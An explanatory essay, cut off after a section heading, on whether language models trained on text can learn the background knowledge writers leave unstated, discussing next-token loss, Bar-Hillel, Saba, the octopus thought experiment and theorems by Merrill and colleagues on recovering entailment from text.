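# Can AI systems learn from text alone the world knowledge that writers take for granted?

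## What the question asks and how a machine learns from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Such programs learn largely from writing that people produced for other people, which leaves out much of what readers are expected to know. For example, a note on a kitchen table might read, "Kettle's just boiled if you want tea." Anyone who understands the note knows several things it doesn't state. They know that the kettle contains water and that the water boiled, not the kettle itself. They know that people make tea by pouring very hot water over leaves, that the water will cool in a while (which is why the writer included "just") and that it would scald them if they spilled it. They also know that the note is an offer, and that the kettle would have boiled whether or not they wanted tea.

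*Background knowledge* is what writers leave unstated because they assume readers already know it. The question is whether a machine that has only the text can learn this knowledge too, and whether it can ever go beyond it. Whether a program can "know" anything in the full human sense is a separate dispute. Here, a system knows a fact if it can use the fact correctly, including in sentences unlike any in its training data.

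### Four kinds of knowledge

The idea that reference works assume knowledge they don't state is older than today's language models. In *CYC*, a paper about a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) distinguished the facts in an encyclopedia from common sense, which "an encyclopedia would assume the reader knew without being told". Their example was that an object can't be in two places at once.

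It is a good example, but giving it put the fact in print. A fact that one writer takes for granted may be the whole point of another text. A cookbook writer assumes readers know that steam is hot, while the writer of a safety leaflet for small children spells it out. So knowledge is background only in relation to a particular text and its readers, and a fact that nearly every writer leaves out may still appear somewhere in a large enough library.

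A machine that learns from text might also draw conclusions or discover something, so we need to distinguish four kinds of knowledge rather than two.

Knowledge is *stated* if a sentence somewhere expresses it, as the note does for the boiling. It is *implied* if it follows from what text states, even if no one has drawn the conclusion. Suppose a book gives the boiling point of water at the summit of Everest as about 70 °C, and a tea merchant specifies water above 90 °C in a leaflet. Together, these imply that a climber with an ordinary open kettle can't make tea on the summit to the merchant's standard.

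*Presupposed* knowledge is the background that writers rely on but leave out. It includes Lenat's common sense, but also much that few people know. Surgeons writing for a journal assume that their readers have studied anatomy for years. A recipe writer who says to knead the dough until it is smooth assumes that the reader can feel when that has happened.

Finally there is what *no writer knew*, such as the effect of a drug that nobody has tried.

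The borders need some care. A theorem that nobody has proved may follow from axioms in any textbook, so text implies it although no writer knows it. A system that proves the theorem has gone past its writers without any new information about the world. The untried drug is different, since finding out what it does will probably take an observation. Implied knowledge also leans on presupposed knowledge more than it seems to: the Everest conclusion holds only if an open kettle can't heat water past its boiling point, which neither the book nor the leaflet would bother to mention. (Plenty of facts that people know fall outside the scheme altogether, like what was in a certain kitchen drawer last Tuesday. No text depends on them, and little in the dispute does either.)

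### How next-word prediction works

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual procedure. Engineers collect a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and remove duplicates, navigation menus and other unwanted material. A *token* is the unit of prediction, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model is a mathematical function with anywhere from millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which start out random.

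At each position in the text, the model takes the tokens so far, up to some maximum number, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that does come next. It computes a penalty, or *loss*, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Write $u_i$ for the token at position $i$, $k$ for the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ for the parameters. The total penalty for a text is then

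$$-\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

and training tries to make it small. (The textbook leaves off the minus sign and maximises the sum, which comes to the same thing.)

In a simplified example, the text so far is "I filled the kettle to make", and only three tokens can follow. The model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "soup" 0.1. The next word in the text is "coffee", so the penalty, using natural logarithms, is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. It would have been 0.51 for "tea" and 2.30 for "soup". If the model had been certain of the right word, the penalty would be zero, and it grows without limit as the probability of the right word approaches zero.

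Then comes the adjustment. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the penalty, and the training program moves every parameter slightly that way. After one such step the model might give "coffee" 0.33 in place of 0.3, and the penalty for the same sentence would drop to 1.11. For the following prediction the context contains the real word, "coffee", even though the model favoured "tea". Only later, when people use the finished model to write, does it have to continue from its own output. (In practice the program works through many positions at once before each adjustment.)

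Two features of this procedure matter for what a model can learn. The first is that it trains the model to match how people write. Suppose that writers follow those six words with "tea" 60% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "soup" 10%. A model that sees only those words gets the lowest possible average penalty, about 0.90, by assigning exactly those probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over the three words gives an average penalty of 1.10. The penalty depends only on the text, not on the things it describes. So if writing gives a skewed picture of the world, for instance because people report the unusual and skip the obvious (*reporting bias*), the best predictor of the writing will have the same skew.

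The other feature is that a model uses one set of parameters for every sentence, so an adjustment that helps with one sentence changes its predictions for others. A model might learn background knowledge this way. After "He tipped the kettle over his bare foot and", the word "screamed" is more likely than "yawned" because the water is hot, a fact the sentence never mentions. A model whose parameters captured that fact would have a lower loss on this sentence, and on others about soup, baths and radiators. But a model could get much of the same benefit by learning only that "kettle", "bare foot" and "screamed" tend to occur together, without representing heat. The two models might have exactly the same loss on familiar sentences, so a low loss does not show which kind of model one has.

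This first and largest stage of training is called *pretraining*. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the model learns about the world as well as language during pretraining, but is not yet much use for specific tasks. Developers then train it further, first on examples of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions.

*Reinforcement learning* often follows pretraining. The system produces its own answers, and the training program adjusts it according to their scores. A score may come from a person who compares two answers or from a program that checks a proof, so it adds information from outside the original text. In pretraining, the right answer is always the token that somebody already wrote, but reinforcement learning can reward a proof unlike any in print if the checker accepts it.

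### The claims in dispute

The *ceiling claim* is that a system trained on human text can know only what that text states or presupposes. The main objection is that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person, could work out the missing knowledge for itself. The *bootstrapping problem* is that a learner needs background knowledge to understand text but has only text to get that knowledge from.

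The ceiling claim and the bootstrapping problem concern different limits, and one could accept either without the other. According to the ceiling claim, a system can learn the knowledge that writers presuppose but can't get beyond it. The bootstrapping problem is that a learner may not acquire even that background knowledge, and so may end up well below the ceiling.

The ceiling claim also leaves unclear whether a system can learn what text only implies. Read strictly, the claim would mean that no system could add two printed numbers unless someone had already printed their sum, which is false because a pocket calculator can do it. A more charitable reading lets the system draw any conclusion that follows from what text states and presupposes. This version is much harder to refute, but it also rules out much less, since it would allow a system to reach a great deal of undiscovered mathematics.

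### What the leading models learn from

The best current systems did not learn from text alone, so their abilities cannot settle this question.

A *text-only model* trains on writing, with no images, sound or action in the world. A *multimodal model* also trains on images, sound or video. The common name "large language model" covers both, and van Duijn and colleagues use it for either depending on the context. Developers' documents are more specific about training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, give rough quantities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the types of data without amounts.

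| Model | Text | Images | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | over 10 trillion tokens | over 1 billion | over 1 million hours of each, partly as transcripts or captions |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | over 10 trillion tokens | over 1 billion | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | included | included | both included |

Related models look much the same. OpenAI applies its description to later releases in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the same mixture for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic (2026) lists text and images as inputs for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its transparency hub.

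All three companies use reinforcement learning too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it with pretraining among the things the model builds on. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning methods that can use multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning material as part of both the text and the images for Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a review of how the model behaved in its reinforcement learning exercises.

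So an impressive result from one of these systems does not by itself show what text can teach. For example, GPT-6 Astra helped to prove something no writer knew, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. Photographs probably contributed little to this result, but reinforcement learning may have contributed a lot, and OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

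Failures are somewhat easier to interpret. If a model trained on a billion images as well as the text still gets an everyday fact wrong, the text alone probably wouldn't have taught it that fact either, unless the question was bad or later training did some damage.

Even the written part of the training data doesn't all come from ordinary writing. Some of GPT-6 Astra's video comes as captions, which may describe things a camera recorded that no author would have thought to mention. OpenAI also trained the model on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's sources of synthetic data include vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, and the text from these models can carry information from the pictures. OpenAI and its vendors also create training data to represent real office work, some of it with experienced professionals. People who write for a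 machine have less reason to leave out what a colleague would know, so this material may state things that ordinary writing takes for granted.

A cleaner test needs a model whose training data outsiders can inspect. Van Duijn and colleagues name BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as model families whose makers have published every part of the training process. These models are much weaker than the commercial systems, so when a small text-only model fails, the cause may be its size rather than its text-only training. The most informative comparisons hold size and method fixed and change only whether the model learns from anything besides text.

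## The argument that text omits what its readers already know

The case for a limit on what text can teach starts from the habit behind the kettle note. In steps, it runs:

1. Writers leave out what they expect their readers to know.
2. A system trained on text has nothing to learn from except what writers put down.
3. No learner can get a fact from text that does not state it.
4. So the system can never know more than the text presupposes.

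The conclusion doesn't follow. If premise 3 is true, the system learns only what text states and perhaps what follows from that. It then can't learn that the water in the kettle is hot, or anything else that writers presuppose, so the limit is much lower than the one in line 4. If the system can learn what text presupposes, premise 3 is false, and nothing in the argument explains why learning should stop there.

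Line 4 combines two claims: that a system can't learn background knowledge, and that it can't go beyond it (the ceiling claim). Omission supports at most the first. The ceiling claim is usually supported by a different argument, that because people wrote the text, a program can predict it without knowing anything that people don't. The best-known versions of the omission argument, from 1960 to 2021, are all about the first claim.

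### Why writers leave things out

Premise 1 has the strongest support. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation try to contribute what the exchange requires, and that listeners rely on this. One of his maxims, as Davies (2000) quotes it, is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and another is to say no more than that. In Davies's example, someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and hears, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The listener works out that the milk has run out and that more is coming. This inference depends on both people knowing that supermarkets sell milk, but it would be very strange for either of them to say so.

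Grice thought the second maxim disputable, because a speaker who says too much may only be wasting time. Teachers and lawyers also state the obvious as part of their work. Premise 1 therefore describes a strong tendency, which is enough for the argument if the exceptions state too little of the background knowledge for a system to learn it.

### From the toy box to the missing text

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gave what became the standard example. A boy has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." If the target language has different words for a playpen and a writing pen, the translator has to choose between them. Any reader picks the playpen at once, because readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel held that no "existing or imaginable" program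 would enable a computer to do the same.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped launch research on machine translation, suggested that enough surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds only for intelligent readers, the people the author was writing for. More text does not help a reader who lacks the knowledge that all its writers take for granted. Even with the same neighbouring words, "pen" means a writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand" and an enclosure in "The inkstand was in the pen".

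Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could give a machine the missing knowledge. He replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs, for example, also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. This is the weakest part of his case, since a machine could store the one number and work out the rest. Bar-Hillel partly conceded this, saying he could imagine a machine making such inferences but knew of no serious proposal for one. The systems he was criticising used dictionaries and rules that people had written, and he did not discuss a program that learns the sizes of things from a large body of text.

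The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the example an unfortunate choice because it suggests that the problem is easily fixed by giving the machine the missing fact about sizes. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) pointed out that the same sentence, whispered in a James Bond film, might mean the opposite of what it means at home, even though the sizes are the same. A program would therefore have to recognise the situation, and it could do so only from further facts, such as what people are wearing or how many insects are in the room. Which of those facts matter depends on a wider situation, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they are already inside a human way of life and never have to identify it from its features.

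This position is more radical than Bar-Hillel's. If Dreyfus is right, much of the background isn't a set of sentences that writers skip, so printing more wouldn't help. But his regress was a problem for programs that must fix the context first and then use it to interpret each word. In a language model, "whispered", "film" and "pen" all affect the probabilities together, so the context doesn't have to be fixed first. Dreyfus also considered a machine that starts with a few reflexes and learns the rest, as a baby does. He conceded that this might avoid the regress but doubted it, and he noted that nobody in AI was trying it.

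Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a more modest case in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI* (2019). They took a scene from a children's novel in which a boy, Almanzo, asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook (a wallet). Mr. Thompson jumps and slaps a hand to his pocket. To understand why, a reader has to know that people often carry wallets in their pockets, that they can drop things without noticing, that they urgently check when something important may be wrong, and that they can feel an object through cloth. The reader also has to apply this knowledge flexibly, since Mr. Thompson would be less alarmed if the missing wallet belonged to Almanzo's grandmother.

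In November 2018 Marcus and Davis gave the story to a leading question-answering model. It got the amount of money and the wallet's owner right, but it answered incoherently when asked what was in the wallet and wrongly said that Mr. Thompson had found it. Marcus and Davis blamed the methods of the time and said they did not think machine reading was impossible. Their test is now eight years old, and it did not show a limit on what AI systems can learn from text.

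The computer scientist Walid Saba argued that AI systems cannot learn from text alone the knowledge that writers take for granted. In *On the Winograd Schema* (2018), he used the name "missing text phenomenon" for everything that speakers leave listeners to fill in. When Dave wants to be a guitarist "because he thinks it is a great instrument", "it" refers to a guitar, which the sentence never mentions. In "The omelet wants another beer", the missing text is the person eating the omelet. In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, a 2021 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Saba concluded that builders of ever larger language models are trying to find something "not even 'there' in the data".

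One of Saba's arguments is about compression. Mathematicians have shown that, under a precise definition of learning, a learner can succeed only if the data are compressible. Speakers leave out whatever listeners can supply, so Saba considers ordinary language optimally compressed and therefore unlearnable.

The argument uses "compressed" in two different senses. A text can leave out what readers know and still be full of patterns that a compression program can use. Ordinary file-compression software shrinks a novel to less than half its size. A language model's predictions can also be used to compress text. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. In the earlier example, "tea" had a probability of 0.6 and would take about 0.74 bits, compared with 1.58 if the three possible words were equally likely. If text were incompressible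 in the sense that the theorem needs, no language model could predict it better than chance.

Saba's other argument uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small" and the same sentence ending in "big". Changing the last word changes what "it" refers to. Yet "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts about equally often, so he argued that statistics can't distinguish the two sentences. He also estimated that a learner would need about 40 million variations of the sentence, because it would need separate examples for suitcases, bags and briefcases.

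That estimate assumes that nothing learned about suitcases carries over to bags. In a language model it can carry over, because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence, and words used in similar ways come to have similar effects. The trophy sentence belongs to a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which random guessing scores 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) records that language models went on to beat the test, and quotes an early critic who expected "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to succeed without any understanding. So the result doesn't settle whether the models reason about size, but it does show that a system can learn to give the right answers from data, which Saba had called implausible.

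### What a whistling kettle does to the next word

By 1995 Lenat and colleagues had put about a million pieces of everyday knowledge into CYC by hand, because they saw no way for a machine to get started by reading. In one of their examples, Mary pours water into a teakettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. The water is cold the first time and hot the second, which a translator into Japanese has to know because Japanese has no single word for both. Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequency do not resolve such questions.

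But the heat of the water affects what people write next here, as it does with the kettle tipped over a bare foot. Suppose the story continues, "The cup felt", and the next word is "hot". A model that doesn't represent the water's temperature might give "hot" and "cold" a probability of 0.3 each and leave 0.4 for everything else. Its penalty is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. A model that represents the water as hot might give "hot" 0.8, for a penalty of 0.22. Training favours the second model, although no sentence has stated that the water is hot.

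Again, the second model may only have learned that "kettle" and "hot" go together. To separate the two possibilities, we need a story with nearly the same words and a different temperature. Say the stove won't light, so Mary gives up and pours the water from the kettle into her teacup. Now the cup feels cold. These are invented probabilities for the correct word, with the resulting penalties:

| What the model has learned | Kettle whistled: "hot" | Stove wouldn't light: "cold" |
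|---|---|---|
| Nothing about temperature | 0.3 (penalty 1.20) | 0.3 (penalty 1.20) |
| Kettles go with "hot" | 0.8 (penalty 0.22) | 0.1 (penalty 2.30) |
| Whether the water has been heated | 0.8 (penalty 0.22) | 0.8 (penalty 0.22) |

The association model does as well as the model that tracks heating on the ordinary story, but worse on the one with the unlit stove. If one story in ten has an unlit stove, the association model's average penalty is 0.43, against 0.22 for the model that tracks heating. If one in a hundred does, the averages are 0.24 and 0.22. The advantage of tracking heating shrinks as these stories become rarer, but it doesn't disappear.

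The evidence that tea is hot is spread over many texts. People in novels blow on their tea, burn their tongues and hold mugs to warm their hands. Some facts that a writer can omit in one language may also have to be stated in another. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a Japanese writer describing the water in Mary's kitchen has to choose between them, and a model trained on translations has that choice in its training data.

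So premise 3 is false as it stands. A defensible version is that a learner cannot get a fact from text if the fact makes no difference to what people write. Learners can still have real gaps in their knowledge. Two different worlds might produce the same text, and then a learner could not work out which one it was in, however much it read (there are proofs about when omitted facts are recoverable). Reporting bias can also make the evidence in text misleading. And even when training rewards learning something, a model of a given size, with a given amount of text, may not learn it.

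### When prediction is harder than writing

This reply to premise 3 shows how a model might acquire the background. A stronger version also counts against the ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "3,599, 59, 61". Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees 3,599 first and has to factor it to predict the factors. Yudkowsky granted that GPT models, OpenAI's series of language models, would fail at this for large primes, but he argued that the task does not get easier because a person produced the text.

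Similar cases are common in ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. A report describes a patient's confusion and tremors, then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The model has to guess the measurement that the doctor copied down, and might give "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%. If the next word is "normal", training adjusts the model's parameters to make that word more likely in that context.

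Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that human ability does not set a ceiling on what a model can learn from text. Nardo illustrates the case for a ceiling with the genome of the next pandemic virus. Nobody knows it, so it won't appear in internet text, and a model can predict that text without having learned the genome. Nardo argues that this reasoning wrongly treats people as the only source of what they write. The internet contains many games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A human may have posted the moves, but a model would have to play chess at Stockfish's level to predict them well.

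Yudkowsky wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Critics commenting on his post rightly objected that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is little guide to how well a particular system will do it. Perfectly predicting coin tosses would also take superhuman powers, but a model could train on them forever and learn nothing. Training on prediction helps only where the text contains a pattern that the model can find. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he was arguing against the claim that training stops rewarding improvement at the human level, and his argument works against that claim. Nardo is also careful to say only that human authorship doesn't rule out a language model mastering chess, not that one will.

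Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares language models to the brain, which on one theory also learns by predicting its next input and builds a model of the world in the process. If the theory is right, prediction is a powerful way to learn. But that doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn from, because the brain's input includes the heat of a cup, while a text-only model gets only what people write about it.

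### What a model knows and what it says

One reply is that even a perfect predictor of human writing will produce only what a human would have written. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example that shows both the strength of this reply and its limits. Doctors write up cases of a new disease that none of them understands. One note describes a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A model trained to predict thousands of such notes does better if it learns how the disease behaves, so it may end up with a theory that no doctor has.

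If the model is given the words "The cause of this disease is", the continuation with the lowest expected penalty is "unknown", because that is what doctors at the time would have written. The model can still use the theory whenever it predicts a fever. Being able to use a fact correctly is the sense of "know" that matters here, so the model can know the theory without stating it.

The rejoinder therefore holds for explanations but not for records, because people write down much that they could not have worked out for themselves. A doctor who could not have predicted a patient's fever can still record it. A model given notes on a new patient and left to continue them may forecast the illness better than any doctor could. Likewise, a model that had learned chess from Stockfish's games would produce superhuman moves if the prompt were the opening of another Stockfish game.

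Whether the doctors' disease breaks the ceiling depends on which inferences the ceiling claim allows. The case notes are evidence for the theory but do not logically entail it. If the claim allows only strict deduction, a model with the theory has exceeded the ceiling. If it also allows good inference from evidence, the ceiling is roughly as high as science could go using existing records, and few people who speak of a ceiling seem to mean one that high.

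Getting a model to state such a theory is harder. One could write a prompt that looks like a paper from a future in which researchers have found the cause. The most likely continuation is whatever people would expect such a paper to contain, which may be persuasive and wrong. This is less of a problem where someone can check the answer, as with a proof. Reinforcement learning changes the incentive by rewarding answers for being correct instead of for being what a person would write. Researchers can also use a *probe*, a simple program that tests whether they can read a piece of information from the model's internal activity.

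A model's mistakes also don't necessarily show a lack of knowledge, because what it writes can differ from what it knows. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors without being prone to them herself. If people often write that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a good predictor will often write it too, whatever else it has learned about joints. A direct question is therefore a poor test of background knowledge in a model that has only been pretrained, particularly because people so rarely write the answer down. A better test is a story like the one about Mary's unlit stove, in which the likely next word depends on the fact being tested.

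## Mathematical results on recovering unstated facts from text

Several theorems since 2021 bear on whether a learner could use what people write to infer the facts they leave out. The debate that prompted these theorems began with a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus and the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar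 messages. But when A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

The story is meant to show that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which involves things outside language. On that definition, it's hard to deny that the octopus is missing something. It couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, because nothing has connected the word with anything it has seen.

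But this doesn't show that its replies will go wrong. To show that, Bender and Koller need the premise that messages contain too little evidence about the islanders' world for the octopus to work out good advice, however many it reads. They mostly assume this premise in the story. In its support, they say that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Like Saba's argument about 40 million variations on the trophy sentence, this assumes that nothing learned from one message carries over to the next.

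Bender and Koller also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but unlike the octopus, most of them did not learn from text alone.

By the same argument, a model that reads only code in a programming language such as Java cannot learn what the programs do when they run. But programmers often include tests that record what a piece of code should produce, and Bender and Koller conceded that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these. They thought this would work only if the model's designers had built in the ability to recognise and interpret tests.

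### When a learner can tell that two expressions mean the same

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a system could learn from such tests. They define an *assertion* as a statement that two expressions have the same value in a given context. For example, a programmer might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. An English counterpart is "This cat is the cat that Mary owns." Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, and people mostly try to say true things, so a large body of text should contain many correct assertions.

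The learner in the paper has a better source of information than text, because it can ask about any two expressions in any context and always receives the right answer. After a finite number of questions about each expression, it must be able to tell whether any two of them have the same value in any context where both can occur.

A learner can sort every expression correctly by meaning if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Arithmetic is like this. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position as a label. For both "2+2" and "7−3" the first match is "4", so they get the same label, although the learner never finds out what four is.

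The proof breaks down when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a language of short programs, each of which checks whether some number $n$ is less than a secret number $M$. The secret is the same in every program, no program reveals it, and it may be infinite. The learner has to decide whether the check is true for every $n$. If it tries values of $n$ up to 1,000 and the check is true each time, $M$ could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the check fails at $n = 1{,}001$. The learner has to stop after finitely many tries, and whatever it concludes, some value of $M$ fits all the results so far and makes that conclusion wrong.

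Besides context-dependence, the proof needs an unlimited range of possible secrets and a standard that allows no mistake in any context. If the programs never used a number above a million, the learner could find out all it needed in 20 questions by halving the range each time. Someone who could run the programs, rather than only read text, would see the same true and false results and have the same difficulty, so the theorem doesn't show that being able to see or handle things would help.

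Real text doesn't meet the assumptions of either theorem. Words like "pen", "it" and "here" change their reference with the context, so English isn't strongly transparent and the positive result doesn't cover it. The theorems also let the learner choose which expressions to ask about and always get correct answers. That is far more help than any library provides, since a library contains errors and can't answer new questions. But the answers show only which expressions are equal, while text has many other patterns a learner could use. Merrill and colleagues write that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", although they expect a similar impossibility to hold there.

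### Omission as evidence

People also tend not to say what their listeners can already infer, as Grice observed. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) showed how a learner could use this habit to recover *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

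Their model speaker has already said $x$, is in situation $w$, and chooses the next sentence $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y))$$

Here $I$ is the information that $y$ gives the listener, $c$ is the cost of saying it (its length, for instance), and $\alpha$ is how much the speaker cares about being informative. A redundant sentence gives no information, so only its cost matters. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$, and $\$$ for the end of a text. The theorem is that $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

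$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The left side compares how often speakers continue from $x$ to $y$ with how often they stop after $x$. The right side makes the same comparison for $y$ followed by itself, where the repetition is completely redundant. If the two sides are equal, $y$ is just as redundant after $x$.

These are invented counts from a large collection of texts:

| First sentence | Text ends there | Next is "I have a cat" | Next is "I have two cats" |
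|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| "I have a cat" | 30,000 | 600 | 3,000 |

Having two cats passes the test for entailing having a cat if "I have a cat" follows "I have two cats" as often as it follows itself. The rates are 200/10,000 and 600/30,000, both 0.02, so it passes. In the reverse direction, "I have two cats" follows "I have a cat" at a rate of 3,000/30,000, or 0.1, but follows itself at a rate of 200/10,000, or 0.02, so having a cat does not entail having two. The repeated sentence serves as a baseline for how rare a merely redundant remark should be. Rarity alone would not be enough, because "I don't have a cat" is also rare after "I have two cats".

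The theorem is relevant to background knowledge because entailment is defined over possible situations, and logic isn't the only thing that limits which situations are possible. If there is no possible situation in which a kettle has just boiled and the water in it is cold, then "The kettle has just boiled" entails "The water in it is hot". People hardly ever add the second sentence. Under the theorem, the rate at which they leave it out is evidence that it is true, so the omissions that were supposed to hide background knowledge from a learner would help to reveal it.

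In an erratum, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen noted that the equation can also hold when $y$ nearly contradicts $x$. Suppose $y$ is true in only one in fifty of the situations where $x$ is true, but speakers in those situations are fifty times as likely to say $y$ as they would be if it were redundant. On average, $y$ then follows $x$ exactly as often as a redundant sentence would.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every text. Estimating those probabilities by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences to test four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For ten-word sentences it would take about $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but people so rarely write the same sentence twice in a row that training does little to make its estimate of $p(yy)$ accurate.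 However, the method worked in a simulation with three possible situations, seven sentences and speakers who followed the rules. Entailed pairs came closer to satisfying the equation than other pairs did, and a simple predictive model needed less text than counting did.

Another theorem in the paper does not assume that speakers avoid redundancy. It says that the complete set of text probabilities determines a relation between sentence meanings, such as entailment or contradiction, if any two possible assignments of meanings that disagree about the relation give at least one text different probabilities. This makes precise the idea that a fact cannot be recovered from text only if it makes no difference to what people write. Real text very plausibly meets this condition for many facts. But the proof gives no method for extracting them, and the computation might be impossible even in principle.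 In the secret number example, any finite $M$ would leave traces in some programs, but no fixed number of questions is sure to find them.

### What happened on real sentences

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the entailment test on language models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used four large collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, plus some artificial pairs.

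The theory implies that an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation, but the models tended to assign entailed sentences higher probabilities than the others. This reversed pattern separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance. In all four collections, it was generally stronger in models that were better at predicting text. The predicted direction held for artificial pairs that depended on "and" and "or", and for most models on pairs about numbers.

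One reason may be that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from several kinds of text and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% of cases on Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news stories. By a conservative estimate, speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains of a lemon in a beer and adds that it was not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. A model of speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something failed to explain the reversal. A model of speakers who give reasons before stating the conclusion might explain it, but doesn't yet predict which kinds of sentence will show the reversal.

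The models might also have misjudged the probabilities, as the paper acknowledges. A simpler concern is word overlap. An entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, which would raise its probability whether or not a model represents entailment. Controlling for length, as the main comparison did, doesn't rule this out. Bender and Koller had already cited evidence that an earlier model relied on overlapping words in one of the same four collections. The experiment therefore shows that text-only models pick up something correlated with entailment, but not that they learned it from what people leave unsaid.

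The redundancy could still help a learner. At about 25 tokens to a sentence, ten trillion tokens of text would contain roughly a billion sentences implied by the ones just before them, even at Wikipedia's low rate. But most would be repetitions and summaries, and few would state facts that writers take for granted, such as that the water in a boiled kettle is hot.

### A limit on understanding a single utterance

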